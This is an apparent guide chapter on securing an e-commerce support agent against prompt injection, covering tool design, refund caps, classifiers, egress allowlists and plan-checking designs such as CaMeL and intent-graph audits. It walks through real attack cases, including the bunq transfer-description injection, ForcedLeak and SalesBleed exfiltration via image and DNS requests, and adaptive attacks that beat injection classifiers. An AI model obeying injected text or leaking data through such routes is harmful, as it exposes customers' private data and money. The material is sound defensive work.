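Joined tables are easy to overlook in any of these designs. Suppose get_order joins each order to the recipient's record, and Ana has sent a gift to Ben, who is also a customer. A filter on the orders table correctly selects Ana's order, but the query also returns the phone number and email address from Ben's account. In the hotel company's database, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once, and the worst link did so in 15.72% of rows. Every table in a query needs the filter, and get_order should return only the columns the agent needs. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* likewise recommends isolating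 or masking fields such as card details.

Reused connections are another risk. Opening a database connection is slow, so programs keep a pool of open ones and pass them from request to request. If the program doesn't reset the customer number each time, Ben's request can run with Ana's scope, even though the query looks correct. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, and later measured the delay at 638 milliseconds each. That figure includes a slow network route, but at three tool calls per turn it would add nearly two seconds to each of the shop's replies. They now think the decision is worth reconsidering. A pool that resets the customer number whenever it hands out a connection would be faster, but someone needs to test the reset.

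### What the filter costs when one user has many tenants

The filter is fast for Ana because the database uses an index, a sorted list of customer numbers, to go straight to hers. A user with several tenants needs a filter that compares each row with a list, and Baig and colleagues found that the obvious ways to write such a filter are very slow.

The database receives the list as a single JSON string. The JSON_CONTAINS function can test whether a row's tenant is on the list, but the database can't look up a function's result in its index, so it scans the entire index and runs the test on each entry. With three tenants on the company's largest indexed table, this took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. The fix is to use JSON_TABLE, which turns the list into a temporary table with one row per tenant. The database then joins the two tables and looks up each tenant in the index. This returned the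 same result in 101 milliseconds.

The repair works only if the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the company's tables had none. It also needs a view to hold the join, but the company's live system uses a query module instead. That system took about one second for ten tenants and ten seconds for fifteen, because the database switched to a worse query plan somewhere in between. With views, twenty tenants took only 1.5 seconds. The researchers blame a missing index for the jump but could not install one to check. These times come from one company's database under live traffic and would differ on another database. An engineer can still expect the same mechanism and should measure its effect with the largest business account before launch.

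### Limiting what the agent can do

Per-user scope limits whose orders the agent can touch, but not what it does to them. Injected text can still make the agent refund the wrong one of Ana's orders. fissible writes in the documentation for Verdict, the software behind the storefront's check, that it limits authority and "does not bound intent". Comparing the call with what Ana asked for is a separate control, but the design of the tools can reduce the damage beforehand.

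Reading and writing should be separate tools with separate credentials. The credential for get_order permits only reading orders, so no flaw in that tool can cancel one. Each write tool should do one thing. In a test by Tenable (2025), a travel agent built in Copilot Studio had a general "update item" action for changing bookings. When the researchers asked it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, it did. A tool called change_travel_date, which accepts a booking number and a date, could not have altered the price however the customer phrased the request. Ynet's *Free flights, leaking credit card data* reports that the same agent also skipped its identity checks and revealed payment data.

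Individual arguments can be limited in the same way. An obvious design for the shop is issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason), with a numeric amount and a free-text reason. A narrower one is issue_refund(order_id, item_id, reason), where the reason comes from a fixed list such as "damaged" or "not delivered". The server finds the price Ana paid for the item, subtracts anything already refunded and sends the rest to the original card. Because the model no longer supplies the amount, it can't make one up or pass the NaN value that defeated Mellafe Zuvic's refund check. fissible's example also removes the order number. The application records which order the conversation is about, and the refund tool uses that one. This is safer still, but it requires the customer to have selected the order on the page, and it suits a refund better than a search.

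The agent will still grant some undeserved refunds, so the shop needs caps. Suppose it lets the agent refund up to €50 without approval, and a customer finds a false story that always gets a refund. A customer with twenty past orders could collect €1,000, so the shop adds a limit of €100 per customer per month. The customer then posts the story on a forum, and 500 others each claim €50 on the same day. None of them has exceeded the personal limit, but the shop has lost €25,000. A daily ceiling of €10,000 on all the agent's refunds together would have limited the loss to €10,000. Once the agent reaches the ceiling, further refunds wait for an employee, which delays some honest customers. The shop should therefore set the ceiling well above the refund total for a normal busy day and alert someone before the agent reaches it.

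Larger refunds need a person's approval from the start, and each approval must apply to one specific action. In fissible's demonstration shop, when a customer asks for a refund, the agent waits while a reviewer signs in separately and sees the details. Once the reviewer approves, the refund goes through exactly once, and a second click produces an error. Verdict ties each approval to the facts of the action, so approval to refund one order can't be used for another. Verdict can also stop accidental duplicates. If the payment service is slow to answer, a model may treat its call as failed and try again, which would refund the customer twice without this protection.

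Orders also change while the agent is working. The lamp may leave the warehouse between the get_order call that showed it as unshipped and the cancel_order call a few seconds later. So cancel_order should check the status again, in the same database transaction as the cancellation.

Finally, the shop can make actions easier to undo. cancel_order can mark an order as cancelled, give Ana a link to restore it, and hold the goods for an hour before releasing them for sale. issue_refund can hold refunds in a queue overnight, because a payment is easy to stop before it is sent and hard to recover afterwards. The delay matters little to an honest customer, since card refunds often take days anyway, and it gives the shop time to notice that 500 people have given the same reason for a refund.

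## Filtering what the model reads and what leaves it

Narrow tools limit what a misled agent can do, but the shop also wants to keep the agent from being misled. Its program can check text before the model reads it, and check the model's output before sending it to a browser or another system. Input checks mostly lower the odds of a successful injection. Output checks can be more reliable, because code can control where data goes without understanding the text.

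### Cleaning the input

The program first checks size and type. If the shop's order numbers have eight digits, the program rejects any other value before it runs get_order. It also asks a customer to shorten any message over 4,000 characters. Tool results need the same checks. An order's status must be one of a few fixed values and its total must be a number, so neither can hold a sentence. An outsider can then put instructions only in the order record's free-text fields, such as the product title, and no title needs more than 150 characters. Many forms allow much longer text. The security company Varonis notes that a public Salesforce form had a description field that accepted up to 42,000 characters, enough for instructions in several steps. Size limits don't block short injections, and an injection often needs only one sentence to work.

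Next, the program normalises the text, which means converting different encodings of the same character to one form. Unicode contains several versions of many letters, as well as invisible characters, and attackers use these to write words that a filter misses but a model can still read. A standard conversion called NFKC turns full-width and decorative letters into plain ones. It does not change lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic а, or most invisible characters, so those need their own rules. Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling and many emoji depend on a few of them. The program should also check the length again after normalising, since NFKC expands one Arabic ligature into 18 characters. Both the classifier and the model must receive the normalised text, or the classifier will check a different text from the one the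 model reads.

Formatting can hide text too, such as white letters on a white page. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which invisible prompts in documents made ChatGPT leak data. A program that extracts text from a document or web page should therefore discard any text a human reader could not see. Normalising removes disguises but does not remove instructions written in plain, visible English.

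Dropping a field is safer than cleaning it. To tell Ana whether her lamp has shipped, the model needs the order's status and some way to refer to the item. It doesn't need the seller's description, the gift message or the warehouse's notes, so get_order shouldn't return them. The model may not need the seller's title either. The shop can give it an item number and the shop's own category name, "lamp", and the program can insert the full title when it displays the reply in Ana's browser. This is a structural control, since text that never enters the context can't influence the model. Dropping the text doesn't work when the task is about the text itself, as when a customer asks what other buyers said in their reviews.

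### Marking retrieved text as data

Developers often add labels to text that the model has to read. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model how to treat each part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, which makes the model less likely to lose track of the request. Both use a few extra tokens and take an afternoon to add.

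Spotlighting and sandwiching work well against attacks that aren't tailored to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. With the benchmark's fixed list of injections, as few as 1% of attacks succeeded. The researchers then ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the injection based on how the defence responds. A language model proposed variations on an injection, a program scored them, and the best one became the starting point for the next round. The success rate rose above 95% against both defences. Competition participants also found 265 working injections against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

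Attackers often presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required. Repeating Ana's request doesn't protect against this, because the model treats the malicious action as part of that request. The result also fits Ye and colleagues' findings on role tags, since delimiters are more tokens in the same sequence. The shop can still use labels against attacks copied from the internet, but shouldn't rely on them for anything else.

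### Injection classifiers and false alarms

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It scores each piece of text, and the program flags anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more messages from innocent customers.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the shop's 120,000 daily messages is malicious, and that the classifier catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, but a classifier this accurate would be a respectable product.

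| Messages per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Harmless | 1,200 | 118,788 | 119,988 |
| Total | 1,211 | 118,789 | 120,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real attack. An employee who spent one minute on each flag would need 20 hours a day to find eleven attacks. The detection rate has little effect on this ratio, because harmless messages outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false flags than real ones. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 with no drop in the detection rate. If attacks are rarer than in this example, an even smaller share of flags will be real.

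Scanning only Ana's messages would also miss indirect injection, so the classifier has to scan tool results too. A six-turn conversation then needs 24 scans, six of messages and 18 of tool results. If each scan has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a shop that ended the chat at every flag would cut off about 21% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.99²⁴).

### The two-cent transfer at bunq

The attacks a classifier misses may also be the ones that matter. In April 2026 the security company Blue41 published a test of the AI assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) explains that the attacker's only action was to send the victim €0.02 with an injection in the transfer's description. When the victim later asked the assistant for recent transactions, the program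 fetched the transfer and put its description into the context. The assistant then showed the victim a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again.

bunq already had filters. A crude injection set them off with high confidence, but the researchers wrote theirs to look like ordinary transaction data, and it passed. Nothing in the description was clearly malicious when read alone. It became dangerous only in combination with the assistant's instructions, the customer's question and the assistant's ability to display a convincing message inside the bank's app. A classifier that sees one field at a time has no access to most of that.

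This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme don't report any attack on real customers. They discussed several fixes with the bank: passing fewer untrusted fields to the model, separating data from instructions, restricting outbound links and watching for unusual replies. They then confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 has a commercial interest in concluding that filters need other defenses alongside them, but its explanation of why the text got through is convincing. The shop's product titles resemble transfer descriptions in the ways that matter here, because a stranger can easily write them and the agent reads them to answer a routine question.

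### Attackers who adapt

The Blue41 researchers tailored one injection to one bank. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, systematically tailored attacks to twelve defences. Some of these were designed to stop injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

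Four of the twelve defences in the study were injection classifiers. The attack beat Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like routine company policy, such as a note that rescheduling a meeting requires deleting a file. A classifier can't flag such notes without also flagging real policies, and the classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem.

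Training the model to ignore injections did no better when the training attacks were fixed in advance. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, let 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeed, but 96% of the adaptive ones. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they must have come from the retrieved text. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this method. Those who knew about it reached 95% by writing conditional instructions that the model ignored when it was only summarising.

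These tests favour the attacker. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and the automated attack on the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score, which the shop would never show a customer. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But the people in the competition often knew little about the defence, and on the scenarios used to compare the two methods, people as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. An attacker who can't see the confidence score can still learn from whether the shop's agent obeys.

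Repetition helps an attacker even if they learn nothing from failed tries. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 tries and about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) over 200.

Repeated attacks on a real system are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 79% after eight, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted every attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%, which still gives a persistent attacker better than even odds. In a restricted coding environment, the same model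 withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A calculation that assumes independence is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system, though it correctly shows that the success rate for single attempts can make a system look much safer than it is.

### How well current models resist injection

Later models resist injections better. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections produced by GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built. One kind of attack GPT-Red discovered is called fake chain-of-thought. The name suggests text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which would resemble the confusion of style and role that Ye and colleagues measured. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

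TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. The direct figure makes the model look more robust than it is, because GPT-Red had also written training material for it. OpenAI scored the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect, so 2.87% of indirect attacks still succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

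Outside tests can give much higher numbers. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, places injections inside long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It adapts its attacks from ones the company's researchers have found in real products, and it uses code rather than a model to check whether each attack succeeded.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
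|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 2.4% |
| Kimi K3 | PromptArmor | 31.4% |
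| Kimi K3.1 Pro | PromptArmor | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor | 91.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost nine times as often in PromptArmor's test as in OpenAI's, and Opus 5 failed five times as often in PromptArmor's test as in Gray Swan's. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises how often its own attacks succeed, so its figures are probably towards the high end. Model makers have an incentive to report low figures. Neither set of tasks closely resembles customer support, so the shop would need to test its own agent to get a useful figure.

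In the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro also did worse than the earlier K3, so upgrading isn't always safe. Training on more injections can leave agents easier to hijack too, as it did in research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated thousands of times.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the shop's 360,000 daily tool results contains an injection. A model that obeys 3% of those 36 injections would follow an attacker's instructions about once a day. The models of 2025 would do so more often, but once a day is still too often for an agent that can issue refunds.

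### Using classifiers as one cheap layer

A shop still has reason to run a classifier despite these results. Nasr and colleagues call classifiers useful but limited, saying they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most people who try to trick a shop's agent will paste something they found online. A small classifier costs little compared with the large model it protects, even at 480,000 runs a day, one for each message and each tool result.

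How the program responds to a flag matters more than the exact detection rate. Ending the conversation cuts off the 1,200 innocent customers. The program can instead remove `cancel_order`, `issue_refund` and `change_email` for the rest of the turn. A customer who only wanted to know where her parcel was won't notice, and one who wanted a refund can use the ordinary form on the website. When the flagged text is a product title, the program can replace it with the item number and continue the conversation.

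Flags also become more informative when the program counts them. If false alarms are independent, a harmless conversation of six messages has about a 0.002% chance of collecting three. Across the shop's 20,000 daily conversations, that would happen once every two or three days, which an employee can easily review. If someone pastes known attacks, the classifier will flag all of the first three about 86% of the time. But false alarms cluster, because a customer whose writing style triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again, so after three flags the program should hand the conversation to an employee rather than ban the customer. Counting flags won't catch someone who has already found wording that the classifier accepts, because their messages won't be flagged.

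The shop can run the classifier on a product title when the seller saves it, as well as when the agent reads it. One alarm then covers every customer who would have seen the product, and a person can review the title before it goes live.

### Controlling where data can go

An injection that gets past all of this still has to deliver data to the attacker. Even a chat reply that only Ana sees can leak her data, because web browsers load images automatically. If a product title causes the model to include an image whose web address contains Ana's home address, her browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the image. Researchers call these attacks "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything. Egress control restricts where data may be sent, including through links and images, usually with an allowlist of approved domains. Browsers can enforce part of this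 through a Content Security Policy, which the website sends with each page to list the sources that page may load from.

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents, has had two well-documented failures of this control. Both began with Web-to-Lead, a public form that adds prospective customers' details to a company's customer records. In ForcedLeak, which Noma Security reported to Salesforce in July 2025, an outsider put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, it also followed the hidden instructions, collected other customer data and sent it out in an image request. The allowlist should have blocked the request, but it still included an expired Salesforce-related domain that anybody could buy for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025).

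Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses on its agents' output. It called the change a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for cases where an injection succeeds. This was the right kind of fix because it doesn't depend on blocking every injection.

A year later, Zenity Labs got around it with an attack it named SalesBleed. The text again arrived through Web-to-Lead, and *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the data left through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A computer has to look up a website's name before contacting it, and the lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner runs, so data inside the name can escape even if no page loads. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished repairing the link filter on 18 August. In April,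 OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) had recorded another set of leaks through public forms, which Capsule Security found in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies patched them.

ForcedLeak got through because the list was out of date, and SalesBleed because the control did not cover every route. Microsoft 365 Copilot has had similar leaks. Zenity describes how EchoLeak, a 2025 attack, sent Copilot data through an image address on a trusted Microsoft domain. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 3 December 2026) describes three new ways to make Copilot leak data, all starting from an email. An egress rule is a structural control, but it covers only the routes its author thought of, and a general office assistant has many routes.

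The shop can close most of these routes by never letting the model write a web address. To link Ana to her order, the agent outputs a short code for "order page", and the program builds the link from a fixed template and the order number. The program deletes any other address from the reply on the server, so the browser has no domain name to look up. It also removes images there and adds product pictures itself. A Content Security Policy is a backup in case the deletion code has a bug. If the policy allows only two or three domains, someone can track when each registration expires.

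A general assistant can't be this strict, because its users want links to the whole web. Blockchain News describes OpenAI's alternative for ChatGPT, a check called Safe Url that detects when a link would send conversation data to a third party, then either blocks the link or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. A support agent rarely needs to link to other sites, so the shop doesn't have to leave this decision to Ana.

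The server that runs the agent needs a similar restriction. Its firewall should allow connections only to the model provider and the shop's own services, and it should block lookups of any other domain name. None of the five tools contacts an outside website, so the rule doesn't interfere with them today. It will matter when a developer adds a tool that fetches tracking pages from delivery companies.

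A reply can also do harm without a link. An injection like the one at bunq could produce a reply telling Ana to phone a number and read out her card details. The program can delete any phone number or email address that is in neither the shop's published contacts nor Ana's own record. It can also search the reply for requests for passwords or card numbers. These checks miss paraphrases, including a phone number spelled out in words, so the page around the chat should carry a permanent notice, which the model cannot edit, that the agent never asks for passwords or card details.

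## Checking each tool call against the user's request

Suppose Ana asks where her order is. The model calls get_order, which returns a record that includes a delivery note from the seller. The shop has started returning this field because customers ask about it. The note contains an instruction to change the account's email address so that the courier can confirm delivery. The injection classifier doesn't flag the note, and the model calls change_email with the attacker's address.

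Per-user scope doesn't stop the call, because Ana is allowed to change her own email address. Fresh authentication probably would, but it would open a form in Ana's browser during a chat about a lamp, and some customers would fill it in. None of the controls so far compares the call with what Ana asked for.

### A list of tools for one request

The simplest comparison uses a list of the tools that this one request needs:

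1. Ana's message arrives. Before running any tool, the program gives a model her message and the descriptions of the five tools, and asks which ones the request calls for.
2. The model answers search_help and get_order. The program stores this list outside the context.
3. The agent calls get_order, which is on the list, so the program runs it.
4. The seller's note enters the context, and the agent calls change_email. The tool isn't on the list, so the program refuses the call, opens no form, and tells the model that the tool is unavailable for this request.
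5. The agent tells Ana that her parcel is with the courier.

The note can't add a tool to the list because the program finalized the list before fetching the note. The list could still be wrong if the model that wrote it misread Ana's message.

A list also fails when the user's task needs the same tool as the attack. An attacker could arrange this by writing in the note that the agent should wait until the customer asks to change her email address, then use the attacker's address instead. If Ana makes that request three turns later, change_email is on the new list and the note is still in the context. The shop can easily fix this tool by removing the address from its arguments and having Ana type it into the form herself. Most tools need their arguments, however, and the designs below differ mainly in how they protect them.

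### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Its strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. For Ana's question, the model would choose "show order status" and the program would display the record on the page, so the seller's note would never reach the model. But the agent couldn't discuss the record with her, for instance to explain whether a late parcel entitles her to a refund.

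The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent do more. The model writes the whole sequence of calls before any tool runs, and the program then carries it out. When Ana asks to cancel her lamp if it hasn't shipped, the plan is to call get_order, check the status, and, if the lamp is still in the warehouse, call cancel_order and issue_refund. Text in the order record can't add a call to this plan.

An injection can still change the content of a planned call. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. An injection in the calendar can't redirect the email, because the plan already contains the boss's address, but it can rewrite the body. Planning calls in advance also works badly for some requests. If Ana asks the agent to sort out whatever went wrong with her last order, the agent can't write the plan before reading the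 order.

### Keeping the model that reads away from the tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes values between them. If the task needs an email address from a document, the quarantined model finds it and the code stores it in a variable, say $ADDRESS. The privileged model can then ask for a message to go to $ADDRESS without seeing the address, and the code fills it in when it runs the call.

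An injection in the document can therefore reach only the quarantined model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, concludes that in this design an injection can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. A wrong answer may be enough for the attack to succeed, because the plan goes on to use it. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

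### Tracking where each argument came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

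Suppose Ana asks the agent to make the contact address on her last order her account address, and change_email still accepts an address. The plan might be:

```
order = get_order(last_order)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the customer's contact address", order)
change_email(address)
```

A hostile note could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. But that address keeps a tag showing that it came from the order record, and a policy can require that new addresses come from Ana. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case in which a recipient taken from an email is still marked as untrusted when the tool is called. The interpreter can then block the action or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

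Tags can miss information that an agent reveals through its choice of action. If the shop added a tool for messaging sellers, a plan might message the seller only if the quarantined model finds a complaint in the order. An injection could then make the model report a complaint exactly when Ana lives in a certain city. The message would contain nothing private, but the seller would learn from receiving it that Ana lives there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that information leaks this way unless the tags also follow a plan's branches.

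Policies that run at each call also can't require something to happen later. The shop may want every cancellation to lead to a refund, but when cancel_order runs, the refund hasn't happened yet. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every step the plan could take, and searches it for a path that breaks a rule such as

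AG(cancel_order → AF issue_refund).

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If the search finds a path with a cancellation but no refund, the planning model receives that path and tries again. The search assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

All these designs depend on the user's message to determine what should happen. Ana might instead write, "The seller sent return instructions with my order. Please do what they say." She would then be asking the agent to take its actions from untrusted text. A plan written beforehand can't include those actions, and a list of allowed actions broad enough to cover them would also allow an attack.

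*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes tool output that supplies a missing detail of the user's task from output that expands the task. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result can supply the file's name but must not add a second recipient. This distinction works as long as the user has specified the kind of action and its target. The paper excludes the case in which a user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains.

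Refusing all outside instructions would break ordinary tasks too. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a website that emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on the next page. A support agent can be stricter than a general assistant. The shop's agent can summarise the seller's instructions and let Ana ask for each step. Each request then gets its own list.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

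Researchers compare these defences mostly on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from simulated email, messaging, travel and banking systems. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker goal in the same system and places an injection in data that the agent will read. The email system, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 attacker goals, which make 240 cases, and the four systems together have 629.

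Ordinary code then checks whether the bill was paid or the money stolen in the simulated system. The researchers did not use a model as the judge because an injection might fool that model too. They report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes properly under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

The paper's best simple defence was a tool filter, in which the model picks the tools for a task before it sees any untrusted data, much like the shop's list. It cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. A filter suits these tests because many of the tasks only read data, while the attacks had to write or send something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack.

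AgentDojo is designed for researchers to add stronger attacks, but many papers still use the ones it came with. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed that a low success rate for those standard attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop a determined attacker.

### The intent-graph audit

A list of tools can be extended with rules about arguments and order. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of each addition. At the start of a task, a model writes an intent graph from only the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool catalogue. The graph lists the task's goals, the tools each goal may use, any argument values the request determines, and which goals must come first. Plain code then checks each call against the graph in a median of 5.7 microseconds.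 At that speed, checking the shop's 360,000 daily tool calls would take about two seconds. Writing the graph takes a median of 3.6 seconds per task.

In one test, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The graph includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the code allows those calls and blocks send_email.

Shavit replayed logs of an older agent, based on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and checked which calls the audit would have stopped. On 76 tasks set aside for testing, attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%. But the audit also flagged at least one call in 40% of the tasks when no attack was present.

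The 3.3% figure depends on catching the attack's first call, which is often a harmless lookup. In the table, an attack instead counts as stopped if the audit catches the first call that could do damage. "Reads exempt" means the audit allows any tool that only reads the user's own data.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
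| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool list | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tool list, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tool list, reads exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Tool list and arguments, reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tool list, arguments and order, reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

The tool list provides most of the protection. Rules about order stop a few more attacks but nearly double the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call, because an agent often has good reason to work in a different order. Exempting reads does not raise attack success in these tests, as long as the exemption leaves out tools that contact the outside world. When Shavit also exempted the tool that fetches web pages, attack success under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out.

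A second model can review the flagged calls. It receives the request, the graph and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so injected text can reach it only through call arguments. This reviewer released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones in a setup with the tool list and argument rules, and with reads exempt. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

AgentDojo's own defences, run with the same agent on the same 76 tasks, give some perspective.

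| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Spotlighting | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Injection classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The tool filter did about as well as Shavit's tool list on security and lost no utility. Shavit does not claim to have beaten it. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the built-in defences ran live while the audit worked on old logs. Old logs can't show whether an agent would have found a way around a refusal, either to finish an attack or to finish the user's task. Shavit tried a live test with GPT-5.2, but none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so there were no successful attacks to prevent. Shavit also did not test attacks designed to defeat the audit.

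The shop can adopt the inexpensive part of this design, the list of allowed tools, without the rest. Its two read-only tools are always allowed, so a small model only has to decide from Ana's messages whether she wants to cancel something, get money back or change her email address. It can do this while the agent looks up her order, which hides most of the delay. This adds 120,000 short model calls a day to the existing 480,000.

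### Attacker-chosen arguments to permitted tools

A refund request puts issue_refund on the list, and an attacker may then try to use injected text to change which order the agent refunds. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company BillPay, and injected text causes it to pay Mallory instead, so the tool and the amount are correct but the recipient is wrong.

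ToolFence gives each sensitive argument a binding, a rule about where its value must come from. A binding may require the value to match the user's request exactly or to appear in a particular field returned by a particular tool. Arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a greeting, are unrestricted. Each permission also has a budget, so the agent can't use a permission for one payment to make two. A model writes these rules from the user's request and a trusted description of the tools, and ordinary code enforces them. If the agent needs a call that the rules don't cover, a separate model decides whether to add a permission for it.

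On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by only two percentage points. Li and colleagues measured each part's contribution on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, with Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without the bindings. Removing the option to add permissions hardly changed security but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

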